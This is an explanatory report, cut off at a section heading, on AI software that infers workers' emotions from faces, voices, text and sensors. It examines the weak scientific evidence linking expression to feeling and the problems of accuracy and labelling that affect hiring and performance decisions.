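# AI that infers workers' emotions: its errors and biases, and their effect on hiring and performance decisions

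## How AI systems infer emotion at work

Emotion inference is the use of a machine to conclude what a person feels from outward signals, such as facial movements, vocal pitch, the wording of a message or a pulse. Vendors usually call it emotion AI. It is also called emotion recognition, affective computing and sentiment analysis, terms that people often use interchangeably, according to EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, a filing by an American privacy organisation. Employers use the technology on both job candidates and current employees. Software may rate a recorded interview for enthusiasm, prompt a call-centre agent to sound warmer, or chart a department's mood from its chat messages.

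Psychologists disagree about what an emotion is, so this report uses working definitions. An emotion is a fairly short episode and usually has an object, such as anger at a rude customer. A mood lasts for hours or days and often has no clear object. Affect covers both. An expression is an outward movement or sound, such as a smile or a raised voice, and is separate from any feeling behind it. A receptionist can smile all morning while in a bad mood. Cameras and microphones record expressions and other physical traces, not emotions, so anything a system reports about a worker's feelings is an inference.

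Some emotion-inference software picks an emotion from a list. Other software rates valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Anger and boredom are both unpleasant, but anger is high in arousal and boredom is low. Contentment is pleasant and low in arousal.

### One call, from recording to decision

In a hypothetical case, Dana works in an insurer's call centre, and a man calls on a poor line to ask why the company rejected his claim. The phone system records each speaker on a separate channel. Software splits Dana's channel into segments of a few seconds and measures the pitch (how fast the vocal folds vibrate, in hertz), loudness, syllables per second and length of pauses in each. The caller can't hear well, so Dana speaks up. Her pitch rises from 190 to 230 hertz and her pauses get shorter. On a video call, the software would also track points on her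 face and might detect, for example, that she had drawn her brows together.

These numbers go into a model, a statistical program that its developers trained on thousands of earlier clips. People listened to those clips and labelled each one "angry", "neutral" and so on, and the developers treated the labels as the correct answers, or ground truth. For Dana's loudest stretch, the model outputs 0.62 for anger, 0.27 for neutral and 0.11 for sadness. A model of the other sort would output coordinates, perhaps −0.4 for valence and +0.7 for arousal on scales from −1 to 1. Either way, the output reflects how closely Dana's sounds resemble those that other listeners called angry.

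The vendor or the employer has also chosen a cut-off, here 0.6, above which a stretch of a call counts as negative. Dana's stretch scored 0.62, so it counts. By Friday, nine of her 60 calls (15%) are marked negative, compared with 8% for her team, and the supervisor's dashboard shows her name in red. It doesn't show the 0.62 or that the line was bad. If the supervisor plays the call back, they will probably notice the mistake within a minute. But they have 14 other agents to look after, and they can book Dana a coaching session and lower her quality score without listening to anything.

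Commercial products perform every step of this process. *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023), written for the Vienna research institute Cracked Labs, examines the manuals and marketing of call-centre software. Observe.ai sells a program that assesses mood from tone of voice, speech rate and volume, which the company says was trained on 10 million hours of customer service calls. Supervisors get a dashboard meant to identify the top and bottom performers. Cogito's software works during the call. When it classifies the customer's emotion as negative, it prompts the agent on screen to show empathy, and the supervisor can see who spoke too fast, interrupted or left long silences. CallMiner gives each agent a single score. The company's sample screen shows a score of 87.5 beside a note about a lack of politeness and compliments. A manager whose call centre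 used CallMiner in 2018 estimated that a worker saw three to five prompts a minute.

Software can affect workers without scoring their own feelings. Christl calls this "refractive surveillance", a term the scholars Karen Levy and Solon Barocas coined for data about one group that helps an employer control another. An employer that scores callers' satisfaction is, in effect, also scoring the agents who took the calls. NICE, another vendor, advertises a module that sets an agent's payment using four measures, two of which are customer satisfaction and a quality score. Whether such a quality score includes tone of voice depends on the employer's set-up. Christl worked from documentation and found it unclear how employers actually use these functions.

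### What the systems measure

Patent applications indicate what developers would like to measure, because applicants must explain how an invention works and what it is for. For *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, Boyd and Andalibi (2023) searched US applications in December 2020, found 879 that involved automated emotion recognition, and read in full the 86 that mentioned workers or job candidates. Text was the most common input (about 40 of the 86), followed by speech (37) and images of faces (25).

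**Face video.** The software finds the face in each frame and locates points on it, such as the corners of the lips and the ends of the brows. It measures how far these points have moved and passes the result to a model. This last step can be very crude. *The Body-Algorithm-Emotion Loop* (2026) describes an art installation in which a camera measures the curve of a visitor's smile, and a program compares it with a threshold and gives the visitor a verdict. A prototype at the office-space company WeWork seems to have been almost as crude. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reports that an executive there suggested tracking moods across the company's buildings, but that an uncomfortable smile was enough for a high score.

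Commercial products use more varied emotion labels. Ellen Cushing, who wrote The Atlantic's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance* in May 2026, tried MorphCast on her own face during a meeting with her boss. According to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*, the program rated her generally "amused", "determined" and "interested", and occasionally "impatient". Some inventors want to detect emotions that don't show in facial expressions. Boyd and Andalibi found a patent application in which the inventors claimed that haemoglobin concentration, estimated from images of the face, would reveal the "more than 90%" of emotions that people feel but do not show. The applicants did not address whether a camera can measure haemoglobin reliably in different settings.

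Systems that infer emotion from voice can use how a person speaks, what the person says, or both. Voci Technologies, another company in Christl's study, combines acoustic features with scores for the words and reports whether emotion in a call is positive, negative, improving or worsening. Scoring the words requires a transcript, so any transcription error carries over into the score.

**Text messages.** Sentiment analysis classifies writing as positive, negative or neutral. Older programs give each word a fixed score from a list, while newer ones run the whole message through a language model, which handles negation and sarcasm better. Employers can run it on email or chat and plot the results by week. Green (2026) reports in *Employee listening* that the analysis can detect a fall in a team's mood but not its cause. The mood might fall because of a bad manager, a death in someone's family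 or a technical problem that is holding up work.

**Body sensors.** Pulse, breathing and sweat on the skin vary with bodily activation, so they mainly indicate arousal. A pulse of 110 can come from fear, delight or climbing stairs. The Decoder reports that the furniture maker Framery has tested office chairs with sensors for heart rate, breathing rate and nervousness. Nervousness is an inference rather than a measurement. Wearable badges combine several signals. ITPro's *Workplace monitoring* described British trials of a Humanyze lanyard device that had a microphone, an accelerometer and GPS, and assessed stress from tone of voice. Deloitte, a high-street bank, a retailer and parts of the NHS took part, and 90% of the workers opted in.

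Brain-wave headbands use electrodes against the scalp to pick up the small voltage changes that arise when many nerve cells are active together, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). Devices that now carry neural sensors include earbuds, headsets and safety helmets, according to The Psychologist, a British magazine. The vendors it names, including Emotiv and Neurable, make more claims about attention, engagement and productivity than about specific emotions.

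**Typing and movement.** Some systems infer emotion from how a person types, clicks, sits and walks, on the assumption that stress or anger changes these behaviours. About 13 of the patent applications include computer behaviour such as keystrokes and mouse movement, and about 20 include posture, gesture or other bodily movement. Keystrokes are easy to gather because many employers already record them. Boyd and Andalibi cite a figure that 45% of employers record every keystroke on company devices.

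Of the 86 applications, 49 combine several inputs. One lists weather data, location history, purchases, family information and criminal record, and another proposes to consider how the worker's favourite sports team is doing. Boyd and Andalibi suspect that such lists are partly meant to keep competitors out or to hide the real purpose, but a company that built what it described would be collecting all this from workers who could not realistically refuse. Forty-one of the applications do not describe their training data, so outsiders cannot judge whose faces and voices the models learned from.

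### Fatigue, personality, lies and identity

Vendors often bundle emotion inference with software for other purposes, and all of it may use the same camera. It is useful to distinguish these functions because evidence for one does not support another, and different legal rules apply to them.

Fatigue detection concerns a bodily state, such as whether a driver is nodding off, rather than an emotion, since a tired driver may be cheerful. Equitable Growth (2026) describes cameras in truck cabs that track whether drivers are watching the road, and separately lists AI assistants that track tone and emotion in call-centre conversations. Fatigue detection is also easier to check than emotion inference, because people can see closed eyelids or a truck drifting out of its lane.

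Personality scoring infers lasting traits, such as conscientiousness, while emotion inference is about a single episode. One interview product may label a smile "happy" and another may label the same smile "agreeable", which implies something about how the candidate will behave for years. Five of the applications that Boyd and Andalibi read included personality as an output.

Lie detection appeared in two of them. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and no single emotion accompanies lying. A system that treats nervousness as a sign of deceit therefore makes two inferences, first that the person is nervous and then that the nervousness indicates lying.

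Face identification, which establishes who somebody is, often relies on the same mapped points of the face as emotion recognition, and many of the patent applicants claimed to do both. Boyd and Andalibi point out that a system combining the two could infer an emotion correctly and still enter it in the wrong employee's record.

Some workplace monitoring doesn't infer feelings, even if the marketing suggests it does. Burger King's headset chatbot, Patty, is a borderline case. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes it as tracking whether cashiers neglect to say please and thank you, which only requires counting words. The Decoder describes it as evaluating employees' interactions for friendliness. A friendliness score based on manners is a judgement of conduct, but it becomes emotion inference when someone takes it to show how the cashier feels.

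### From facial coding to affective computing

The psychologist Paul Ekman developed much of the theory behind software that infers emotion from faces. Starting in the 1960s, he showed photographs of posed expressions to people in several countries, including villagers in New Guinea who had had little contact with outsiders. He argued from their answers that all humans share a small set of basic emotions, each with its own facial expression. The six usually listed are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. In 1978, Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, a manual for describing any facial movement as a combination of numbered "action units". For example, unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, unit 6 raises the cheeks, and unit 4 lowers the brows.

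The manual describes muscle movements. Labeling "units 6 and 12" as "happy" requires a further theory, that this combination goes with happiness, and many psychologists dispute it. A program identifies the movements and infers the emotion in a fraction of a second, which makes the two steps look like a single measurement. This approach still appeals to programmers because a short list of labels and a checklist of visible movements are what they need to train a classifier.

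Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the MIT Media Lab, gave the field its name with a 1995 report and a 1997 book, both titled *Affective Computing*. Picard argued that computers would serve people better if they could recognise and respond to their users' feelings, and drew on voice and bodily signals as well as faces. In 2009, Picard and Rana el Kaliouby founded Affectiva, which found early customers in advertising research. Cogito, the maker of the empathy prompts, also came out of MIT, and Christl notes that it received initial funding from the US defence research agency DARPA.

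It is hard to tell how far current products rely on Ekman's six basic emotions. The Atlantic reports that many emotion-AI products base their rubrics on them, while Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* says that some do. Boyd and Andalibi found that the patent applicants more often chose their own set of emotions than used the standard six. Where the applications named emotions, the lists ran from three to 22 entries. Some systems targeted only negative states. Two detected only anger, and another was to detect tiredness, stress, disrespect and a "negative attitude to work", which psychologists do not classify as an emotion.

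### Products, patents and the extent of use

Companies sell these systems, and some large employers use them. The insurer MetLife monitors the pitch and tone of its call-centre agents, according to The Decoder's account of Cushing's report. The Slack integration Aware and Microsoft's Azure cloud service offer sentiment analysis of internal messages, and the start-up Imentiv markets emotional analysis for hiring. Microsoft offers this text analysis even though it announced in June 2022 that it would retire emotion recognition from its face-analysis service, as longform.social recounts.

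Companies have practical reasons to buy AI that infers emotion. According to Scientific American, Airtame, a company of about 100 people, could receive hundreds of applications for a job in marketing or design. Gray, who worked there, felt that hiring often depended on whether somebody happened to like the candidate, and wanted something "tangible" to weigh against that.

Patent filings show that large technology companies are interested in inferring emotion. A Financial Times column republished in the Irish Times lists applications from Microsoft to record body language and expressions in meetings, from Amazon to track emotions by voice, and from Nvidia to infer them from audio. Toohey's *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings* (2026) describes a device that would record its wearer continuously and draw on sighs and laughter. MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks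 Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) adds tone, pace, pauses and breathing to the list of signals, though the article is about advertising rather than workplaces.

Of the patent applicants, Snap, the company behind Snapchat, is the most explicit about employment. The Daily Upside's *Snap patent brings emotion detection to workplace surveillance* quotes its proposal to store workers' emotions in an employee record, where they could inform layoffs and the promotion of staff with a "positive attitude towards customers". Boyd and Andalibi open their study with the same wording, and found other applicants who expected employers to hire, fire or call the police based on an estimate of emotion. However, most patents never become products, according to The Irish Times, and applicants have a strong incentive to claim more than they will build.

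Actual use is much harder to count. Gartner, a consulting firm, estimates that nearly two-thirds of large US companies monitor employees in some form, but that includes location tracking and screenshots. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six of them about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. In the United States, 90% said their firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. The survey item closest to emotion inference covers monitoring the "content or tone" of conversations, calls or emails. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), from the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, gives the American figure for monitoring conversations as 55%. But a firm that only scans email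 for leaked documents would also count under this item, and the tools need not involve AI. So 55% is at best an upper limit on the share of American firms that infer emotion from voice and text, and the true share could be far lower.

Market estimates differ too much to be useful. The Atlantic cites one in which the global market triples to nine billion dollars by 2030, which implies about three billion now. Corvite and colleagues (2023) cite another in which it grows from 23 billion in 2022 to 43.3 billion by 2027. Both forecast growth, but the second starts more than seven times higher, and at an earlier date, so the two must be counting different things. Adoption forecasts are also doubtful. Boyd and Andalibi repeat a prediction that half of all organisations would adopt emotion recognition by 2024, but the OECD's survey has no data that could confirm it.

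Vendors' customer numbers also need careful reading. Genesys says that 4,000 organisations use its call-centre platform to manage 720,000 workers. Those organisations could easily start inferring emotions, because Observe.ai, Cogito and CallMiner all offer add-ons for the platform, but the figures don't show how many have. Outsiders have few ways to find out. Tech Brew reports that only a handful of American states require employers to tell workers about electronic monitoring.

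## Whether faces, voices and behaviour show what a person feels

The software in the insurer's call centre scored one stretch of Dana's call 0.62 for anger because it resembled clips that listeners had called angry. Those listeners' judgements don't establish whether people who sound like that usually are angry. Psychologists have argued about this question for decades, mainly in relation to faces, and every product that infers emotion depends on the answer. They agree that facial movements aren't random, but disagree about how closely particular movements go with particular feelings, and so about how much a person or machine can conclude from seeing one.

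### Rival theories of expression

The basic-emotion view grew out of Ekman's work. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, describe it as holding that emotions are hardwired and that the face genuinely displays them, whoever is looking. The view allows for some variation. The typical pattern for anger is lowered brows, wide eyes and tightened lips, but one angry person may narrow their eyes and another may not lower their brows. Defenders attribute larger departures to something separate from the emotion, such as display rules, which are norms about what feelings people may show. On this view, an employee who smiles through an unfair reprimand is angry and hiding it.

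Critics sometimes attack a cruder theory than the one psychologists hold. Dacher Keltner, a Berkeley psychologist, co-wrote a reply pointing out to one critic that Darwin claimed universality only for a specific set of expressions.

The classic evidence comes from matching tasks like Ekman's, in which people choose the word from a short list that best fits a posed face. Westerners choose the expected word about 85% of the time, according to an essay on Lisa Feldman Barrett's website, and people in eastern cultures do so less often. Other studies ask people to produce the faces. In New Guinea, Ekman read short stories to Fore villagers and asked them to show how their faces would look if they were the person in the story. He then showed videotapes of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose from six emotion words and so would have been right about 17% of the time by guessing. The students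 picked the intended word for 73% of the happy faces, 68% of the sad ones and 51% of the angry ones, but for only 27% of the surprised and 18% of the fearful ones. The review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes the Americans' accuracy as high, which is fair for happiness and sadness but generous for anger, and wrong for fear, where they did about as well as guessing.

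Later work has extended the list of emotions. Students in China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States acted out 22 of them, including awe at suddenly seeing an enormous waterfall. Across the five countries, their awe expressions shared 63% of their elements, according to *The expression of awe*. But an emotion can evolve without a distinctive facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* argues that an emotion has a visible signal only if showing it to others benefited our ancestors on balance. Showing fear of a dangerous animal, for example, can warn one's children. Jealousy, envy and regret seem to have no distinctive facial expression, so a camera in a meeting room could not identify envy of a promoted colleague even if the basic-emotion view were entirely correct.

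Barrett, a psychologist and neuroscientist at Northeastern University, is the best-known advocate of the constructionist view. It holds that "anger" names a widely varied collection of episodes, such as fury at a cheating supplier and irritation with a printer. The brain assembles each episode from the state of the body, past experience and the situation, and facial expressions vary to suit the occasion. Because the view posits no core expression of anger from which others depart, it needs no special explanation for an angry employee who smiles. Barrett told The Atlantic, in a passage that the Association for Psychological Science reposted in May 2026, that movements of the face and body "don't have inherent emotional meaning. They have relational meaning."

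*Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) sets out the idea, from appraisal theory, that individual facial movements come from how a person judges a situation, and that observers infer an emotion from these judgements. If lowered brows accompany the judgement that something is in the way, they will appear when someone is angry, but also when someone is puzzling over a spreadsheet.

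### What a scowl would have to show

Barrett's Wall Street Journal article *Think AI Can Perceive Emotion?* opens with a job applicant who scowls while thinking about a difficult question. An AI model analysing the camera footage labels the applicant angry, and the company rejects the applicant for seeming too quick to anger. The model has inferred a hidden cause from a visible movement, which psychologists call a reverse inference.

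Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, asked what would justify inferring an emotion from a facial expression. Their first criterion is reliability, meaning how often people who feel an emotion show the expression linked to it, such as how often people scowl when they are angry. Following a convention in the field, they count 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

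A scowl has low specificity as a sign of anger if people also scowl when they are confused, concentrating or suffering from indigestion, no matter how reliably they scowl when angry. (Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for the true-negative rate.) Generalisability is whether both results hold for other people, in other cultures, and in an office as well as a laboratory. A scowl might be a good sign of anger among American students watching film clips but a poor one among Korean engineers in a budget meeting.

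Specificity (how rarely people scowl when they aren't angry) can matter more than reliability (how often they scowl when they are), though reliability gets most of the attention. Suppose a company's software examines 1,000 moments from job interviews, and the candidate is angry in only 20 of them, since people seldom lose their temper while asking for a job. Angry candidates scowl 35% of the time, which gives seven scowls. The others scowl 10% of the time, because they are thinking or the screen is too bright, which gives 98 more. Only one scowl in 15 therefore comes from anger. If every angry candidate scowled, that share would rise only to about one in six, but if the others scowled just 1% of the time, it would rise to about four in ten.

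The review's fourth criterion is validity, which requires that the person really be in the state that the expression supposedly reveals. To find out whether angry people scowl, a researcher first has to know who is angry, and no blood test or brain scan can settle that. Researchers instead ask the participants, ask onlookers, or assume that an insult makes people angry. Barrett and colleagues conclude that such studies measure agreement between human judgements, although researchers often call it accuracy.

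### How often feeling and expression coincide

Five scientists from psychology, neuroscience, engineering and computer science wrote the 2019 review, and they started with opposing views, according to The Wall Street Journal. The review covered Ekman's six emotions and drew on studies of adults in rich countries and in small, remote societies, of infants and children, and of people born blind. It examined separately what people's faces do during an emotion and what observers read into faces.

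For the first question they relied mainly on a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, that covered 47 studies and 3,599 participants. On average, people made the predicted expression in 19% of emotional episodes, and the averages for individual emotions ran from 15% to 25%. That is more often than chance would produce, so emotion and expression are linked, but in most episodes people didn't make the predicted expression. Specificity was unknown, because most studies didn't record how often people make the same face without the emotion. This is a serious gap for anyone selling the software, because they need evidence for figures such as the share of calm candidates who scowl, which the interview example assumed to be 10%.

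Americans scowl when angry about 35% of the time, according to The Decoder's summary of the Atlantic feature. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives the same figure, but for people in urban cultures, and includes those who make only some of the movements of a scowl. In July 2019, Barrett had given a figure of about 25% in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019). The estimates depend on which studies a researcher pools and how much of a scowl counts as one, but all fall in the weak range.

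Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, concluded that the six emotions they studied do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. When they required the full expression, as coded with Ekman and Friesen's manual, emotion and expression occurred together 13% of the time. When they also accepted partial expressions and other coding systems, the figure rose to 23%. The average correlation between how strongly people reported feeling an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

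Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They pointed out that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects in that field and personality psychology. They also objected that Durán and Fernández-Dols had excluded two kinds of studies from their main analysis of happiness: studies of "amusement" and studies that compare each person with themselves at different moments. Witkower and colleagues expect the effects to be larger with these included.

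They have a good theoretical case, because a correlation of 0.30 across dozens of studies would be very hard to explain if emotions had no characteristic expressions. But software that judges individuals needs a stronger correlation than one that counts as large in social psychology. Squaring 0.30 gives 0.09, so differences in how strongly people feel account for about 9% of the differences in how strongly their faces show it. The other 91% comes from other things, including temperament, who else is present and measurement error. Their point about comparing people with themselves may matter more in practice. It suggests that a face is more informative when the observer knows how that person usually looks, as a friend or long-standing colleague would, but the software in Dana's call centre compared her with strangers.

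Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies which suggest that people's faces often don't show what they feel, even when the emotion is stronger than a film clip usually produces in a laboratory. Researchers watched judo fighters who had just won their matches, looking for the smile that raises the cheeks as well as the lips, which many psychologists regard as the sign of authentic happiness. Only eight of 55 winners smiled this way in the first study, and 25 of 119 in the second. Whether a fighter was interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter reported being.

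People's readings of faces are less reliable than matching tasks suggest. A list of words helps people in ways they may not notice. Someone who hears a story about anger and must choose between a scowl and a smile can get the answer by ruling out the smile. When researchers drop the list and ask people for their own words, agreement falls. In one study across five language groups, about 40% of the labels people gave the standard angry face were "anger" or a synonym. Studies of babies suggest that observers can also read into a face what they expect to see. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave infants a cookie, took it away and recorded scowls, which they interpreted as anger. One of them, Joseph Campos, later concluded with other colleagues that these movements go with distress in general.

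Barrett and colleagues concluded that nobody can confidently infer anger from a scowl or happiness from a smile. In their view, commercial software detects facial movements, and companies are mistaken to call these emotions. Barrett and colleagues allowed that software might one day infer what a person feels if it combined facial measurements with a good deal of context, such as what had just happened and the person's own history.

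### Actors, home videos and other countries

Emotion should be easier to read from professional actors' faces than from most people's, because actors' work depends on audiences understanding them. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau and colleagues (2021) studied photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. One group rated how far each scenario would evoke each of 13 emotions. The researchers then coded the actors' facial movements and used machine learning to look for a consistent expression of each emotion. They found moderate reliability and specificity only for fear, happiness and surprise. Another group judged the photographs without the scenarios and then with them, and the scenarios changed their judgements. Detailed scenarios may evoke several emotions at once, which would make consistent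 expressions harder to detect, but most situations at work also evoke several emotions. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* illustrates the effect of context with a person who has a furrowed brow, squinting eyes and a turned-down mouth, and who looks angry until one learns that they are trying to read a menu without their glasses.

*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) is the most ambitious study on the other side. It tested whether people around the world make similar faces on similar occasions, using 6 million public videos from 144 countries. First, English-speaking raters in India labelled 186,744 short clips with words such as "awe" and "anger". The raters had no training or definitions, because the researchers wanted an ordinary person's impression (Cowen and Prasad, 2021, *Understanding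 Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*). The researchers then trained a neural network to reproduce these labels, and used a second network to sort 3 million phone videos by what was happening in them, such as a wedding or a practical joke. Since the second network might have used faces as clues, they repeated the analysis on another 3 million videos with a network that used only the titles and descriptions.

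Each of the 16 expressions had distinct associations with particular occasions. Faces labelled "awe" were more common in videos of fireworks, "triumph" at sporting events and "pain" in weightlifting. Across 12 world regions, 70% of these associations were shared, and neighbouring regions generally resembled each other more than distant ones did. The 70% figure measures how similar the pattern of faces and occasions is from one region to another. It doesn't show how many people at a fireworks display look awed, or whether those who look awed feel awe.

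Nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. Cowen acknowledged in Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements". The same expression at a match might accompany a more pleasant feeling in one culture than in another. Jeffrey Cohn, a psychologist who reviewed the paper for the journal, said that linking expressions to context was "a long way from" knowing what a given expression means. Barrett objected to the labels. The raters all came from one country and had to choose emotion words such as "anger" rather than descriptions such as "scowl", so the network learned their beliefs about faces as well as the faces themselves. The people in such videos may also be unrepresentative, because those who film a party and post it have often been performing for the camera.

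A 2024 study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, filled part of the gap by asking people what they felt. The researchers recorded 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 emotive videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. The viewers' reports of their feelings varied along 21 dimensions, and facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. This is better evidence for the link between face and feeling than the 6 million videos. But the prediction is statistical, and it held despite what the researchers call "massive individual differences" in experience. Many movements also differed in strength between Japan and the West when the feelings were similar, so software tuned to American faces could easily misjudge how strongly a Japanese employee feels.

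*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* reports that people in six countries agreed on the faces for 12 concepts, including "anger" and "concentration". This agreement is about what faces mean to people, and a thoughtful applicant may not make the face that most people associate with thinking. A good enough model might tell whether Barrett's scowling job applicant is angry or thoughtful, but only if the applicant's expression matches the feeling that people associate with it. Hume AI, which sells emotion-inference software, announced the study on its website, so the finding also has commercial value.

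People in small, remote societies agree less with Westerners about which emotion a face shows. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see the wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, while Westerners see it as fear. A quick raising of the eyebrows, part of the standard expression for surprise, means "yes" in Samoa and is an impolite greeting between adults in Japan. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured people's spontaneous facial expressions during emotions in small, remote societies.

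Cowen, Keltner and two colleagues published their own account alongside the 2019 review. According to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, they argue that people express more than 20 emotions, using the voice and body as well as the face, and that these expressions vary with culture and situation. They are more hopeful than Barrett because they think large models could map all this variety. But they too reject a scheme limited to six emotions and to faces, so vendors whose products use one have little support from either side.

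### Voice, body signals and text

Much of this is also true of the voice. Laughs and shrieks can be very expressive, and Cowen and colleagues count them among the signals of emotion. But call-centre software mostly analyses ordinary sentences, in which a bad line can raise the pitch as easily as anger can, as it did on Dana's call. Barrett's remark about relational meaning also applies to tone of voice. "That's fine" can be warm or icy, and colleagues who have worked together for years can tell which when an outsider can't.

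Body signals such as pulse can be measured without human judgement, but someone still has to judge what a change means. Barrett and colleagues report that blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same in anger, and that it also rises in other emotions. Individual studies often find a bodily pattern that separates emotions such as anger and fear, but the pattern changes from study to study, even when the methods and population are the same. Brain scans have the same problem, so headbands that record much coarser signals seem unlikely to do better. More sensitive instruments may still find a stable pattern.

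Unlike the other signals, text lets people say what they feel. "I'm fed up with this rota" is better evidence of a worker's feelings than a scowl. But writers at work choose their words for a reader, who may be their boss, and the software's categories may not fit what they write. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, note that the main datasets for emotion recognition use short lists of basic emotions, which fold frustration into anger and leave out whom or what the feeling is about. An agent who writes to a customer "I'm furious that they treated you like this" is taking the customer's side, but the message could count against the agent if a classifier reports only "anger".

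### Why work is a hard case

People can fake emotions, and can feel them without moving their faces, as Scientific American observes. Many jobs require both, which researchers call emotional labour. A flight attendant has to look calm during turbulence, and a debt collector may have to sound sterner than they feel. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers for *Emotion AI at Work* (2023) and found that emotion AI may serve to enforce these demands. Software that scores a worker as warm may only be detecting that the worker is following instructions.

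Smiles are a particularly poor guide to what a person feels. According to Barrett and colleagues, people can produce the cheek-raising smile on purpose when they are not happy, and often use it to signal friendliness or submission. Both signals are common at work, where employees smile at customers as part of the job and at the managers who decide their pay. An audience could affect the smiles of people who had just won a judo match, so it will surely affect those of a receptionist.

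Both main theories imply that the link between expression and feeling should be looser at work than in a laboratory, where participants watch films and have no reason to pretend. On the basic-emotion view, workplaces have many display rules, so people will hide more of what they feel. On the constructionist view, facial expressions depend on the situation, and a job interview is an unusual one because the candidate has to please the interviewer throughout. If so, the laboratory figures, which are already weak, are too optimistic for an employer to rely on.

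## How often the systems are right, and by what standard

A vendor that advertises 90% accuracy means that its software's output matched the correct answer nine times in ten. Testers usually base that answer, called the ground truth, on one of three things: what the person reports feeling, what observers agree the person feels, or what emotion a director told an actor to portray. The same software can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

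### Three versions of the correct answer

Marek, a hypothetical hotel receptionist, learned this morning that the hotel is cutting his hours. He checks in a guest with a smile, as his manager has told him to, and a camera records ten seconds of it. If researchers ask Marek how he felt, he says "miserable", and that becomes the label. If they show the clip to five strangers instead, four of them probably choose "happy", and the majority decides the label. If they label the clip as they would an actor's performance, they use the emotion his manager told him to show, which is also "happy".

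Software that outputs "happy" is right by two of these standards but wrong about how Marek feels. More testing of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. Suppose a vendor tests its program on clips of 1,000 receptionists, of whom 300 are unhappy but smiling and 700 feel the way they look. Observers label the 300 as happy. A program that reproduces the observers' labels scores 100% despite being wrong about 300 people, while one that correctly identified how everyone felt would score only 70%.

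Observers' labels are the right standard for some purposes. An employer who wants to know whether guests find Marek friendly cares about the impression he makes, and strangers can judge that. Actors are useful because researchers can record as many examples of fear as of happiness, which they couldn't do by filming a real reception desk. Only self-reports describe the feeling itself, but they have weaknesses too. People forget what they felt or lack a word for it, and an employee whose boss will see the answer has a good reason to say "fine". Even so, a vendor that claims to know what employees feel better than they do needs evidence other than observers' labels.

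### How people label the data

Much research on emotion in speech uses MSP-Podcast, a collection of podcast clips. According to *EMO-SUPERB* (2024), crowd workers listen to a clip and choose anger, sadness, happiness, surprise, fear, disgust, contempt, neutral or "other". They can then add finer labels from a longer list, such as frustration or concern. At least five people rate each clip, and 14,363 people have taken part.

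The listeners often disagree. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) reports their agreement as a kappa of 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The listeners could not agree on a label for 19.4% of the clips. IEMOCAP, a widely used set of acted conversations, has a higher kappa of 0.48, but 25% of its clips have no agreed label.

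Agreement can be much better when speakers act out one emotion at a time. For *EmoTale* (2025), 18 people performed emotional speech in Danish, and annotators then guessed the intended emotion. Kappas between two annotators, and between each annotator and the intended emotion, ranged from 0.71 to 0.85. Different lists of emotions may explain part of the gap between these figures and the podcast listeners' 0.23, but a speaker trying to sound angry is surely also easier to label than a mildly annoyed podcaster.

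Experts rating faces don't agree much more than the podcast listeners did. The benchmark EmoNet-Face-HQ consists of 2,500 AI-generated portraits, each rated by four psychology experts for 40 emotions, from 0 (absent) to 7 (as strong as possible). *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement between two experts averaged a kappa of 0.20, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. For one portrait, one expert rated relief at 7, another at 3, and the other two at 0. On the five emotions where the experts agreed most (elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude), the average was 0.47. Because the people in the portraits don't exist, the labels can only describe how a face looks.

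Other face datasets use photographs from the web, which annotators sort into a few basic emotions. Researchers call these datasets "in the wild" because the pictures come from outside the laboratory, but people pose for everyday photographs too. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) found a significant number of posed pictures in the datasets it examined, and found that models perform differently on posed and spontaneous faces. A good score on one of these datasets may therefore not carry over to employees who aren't posing.

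### When researchers ask the people themselves

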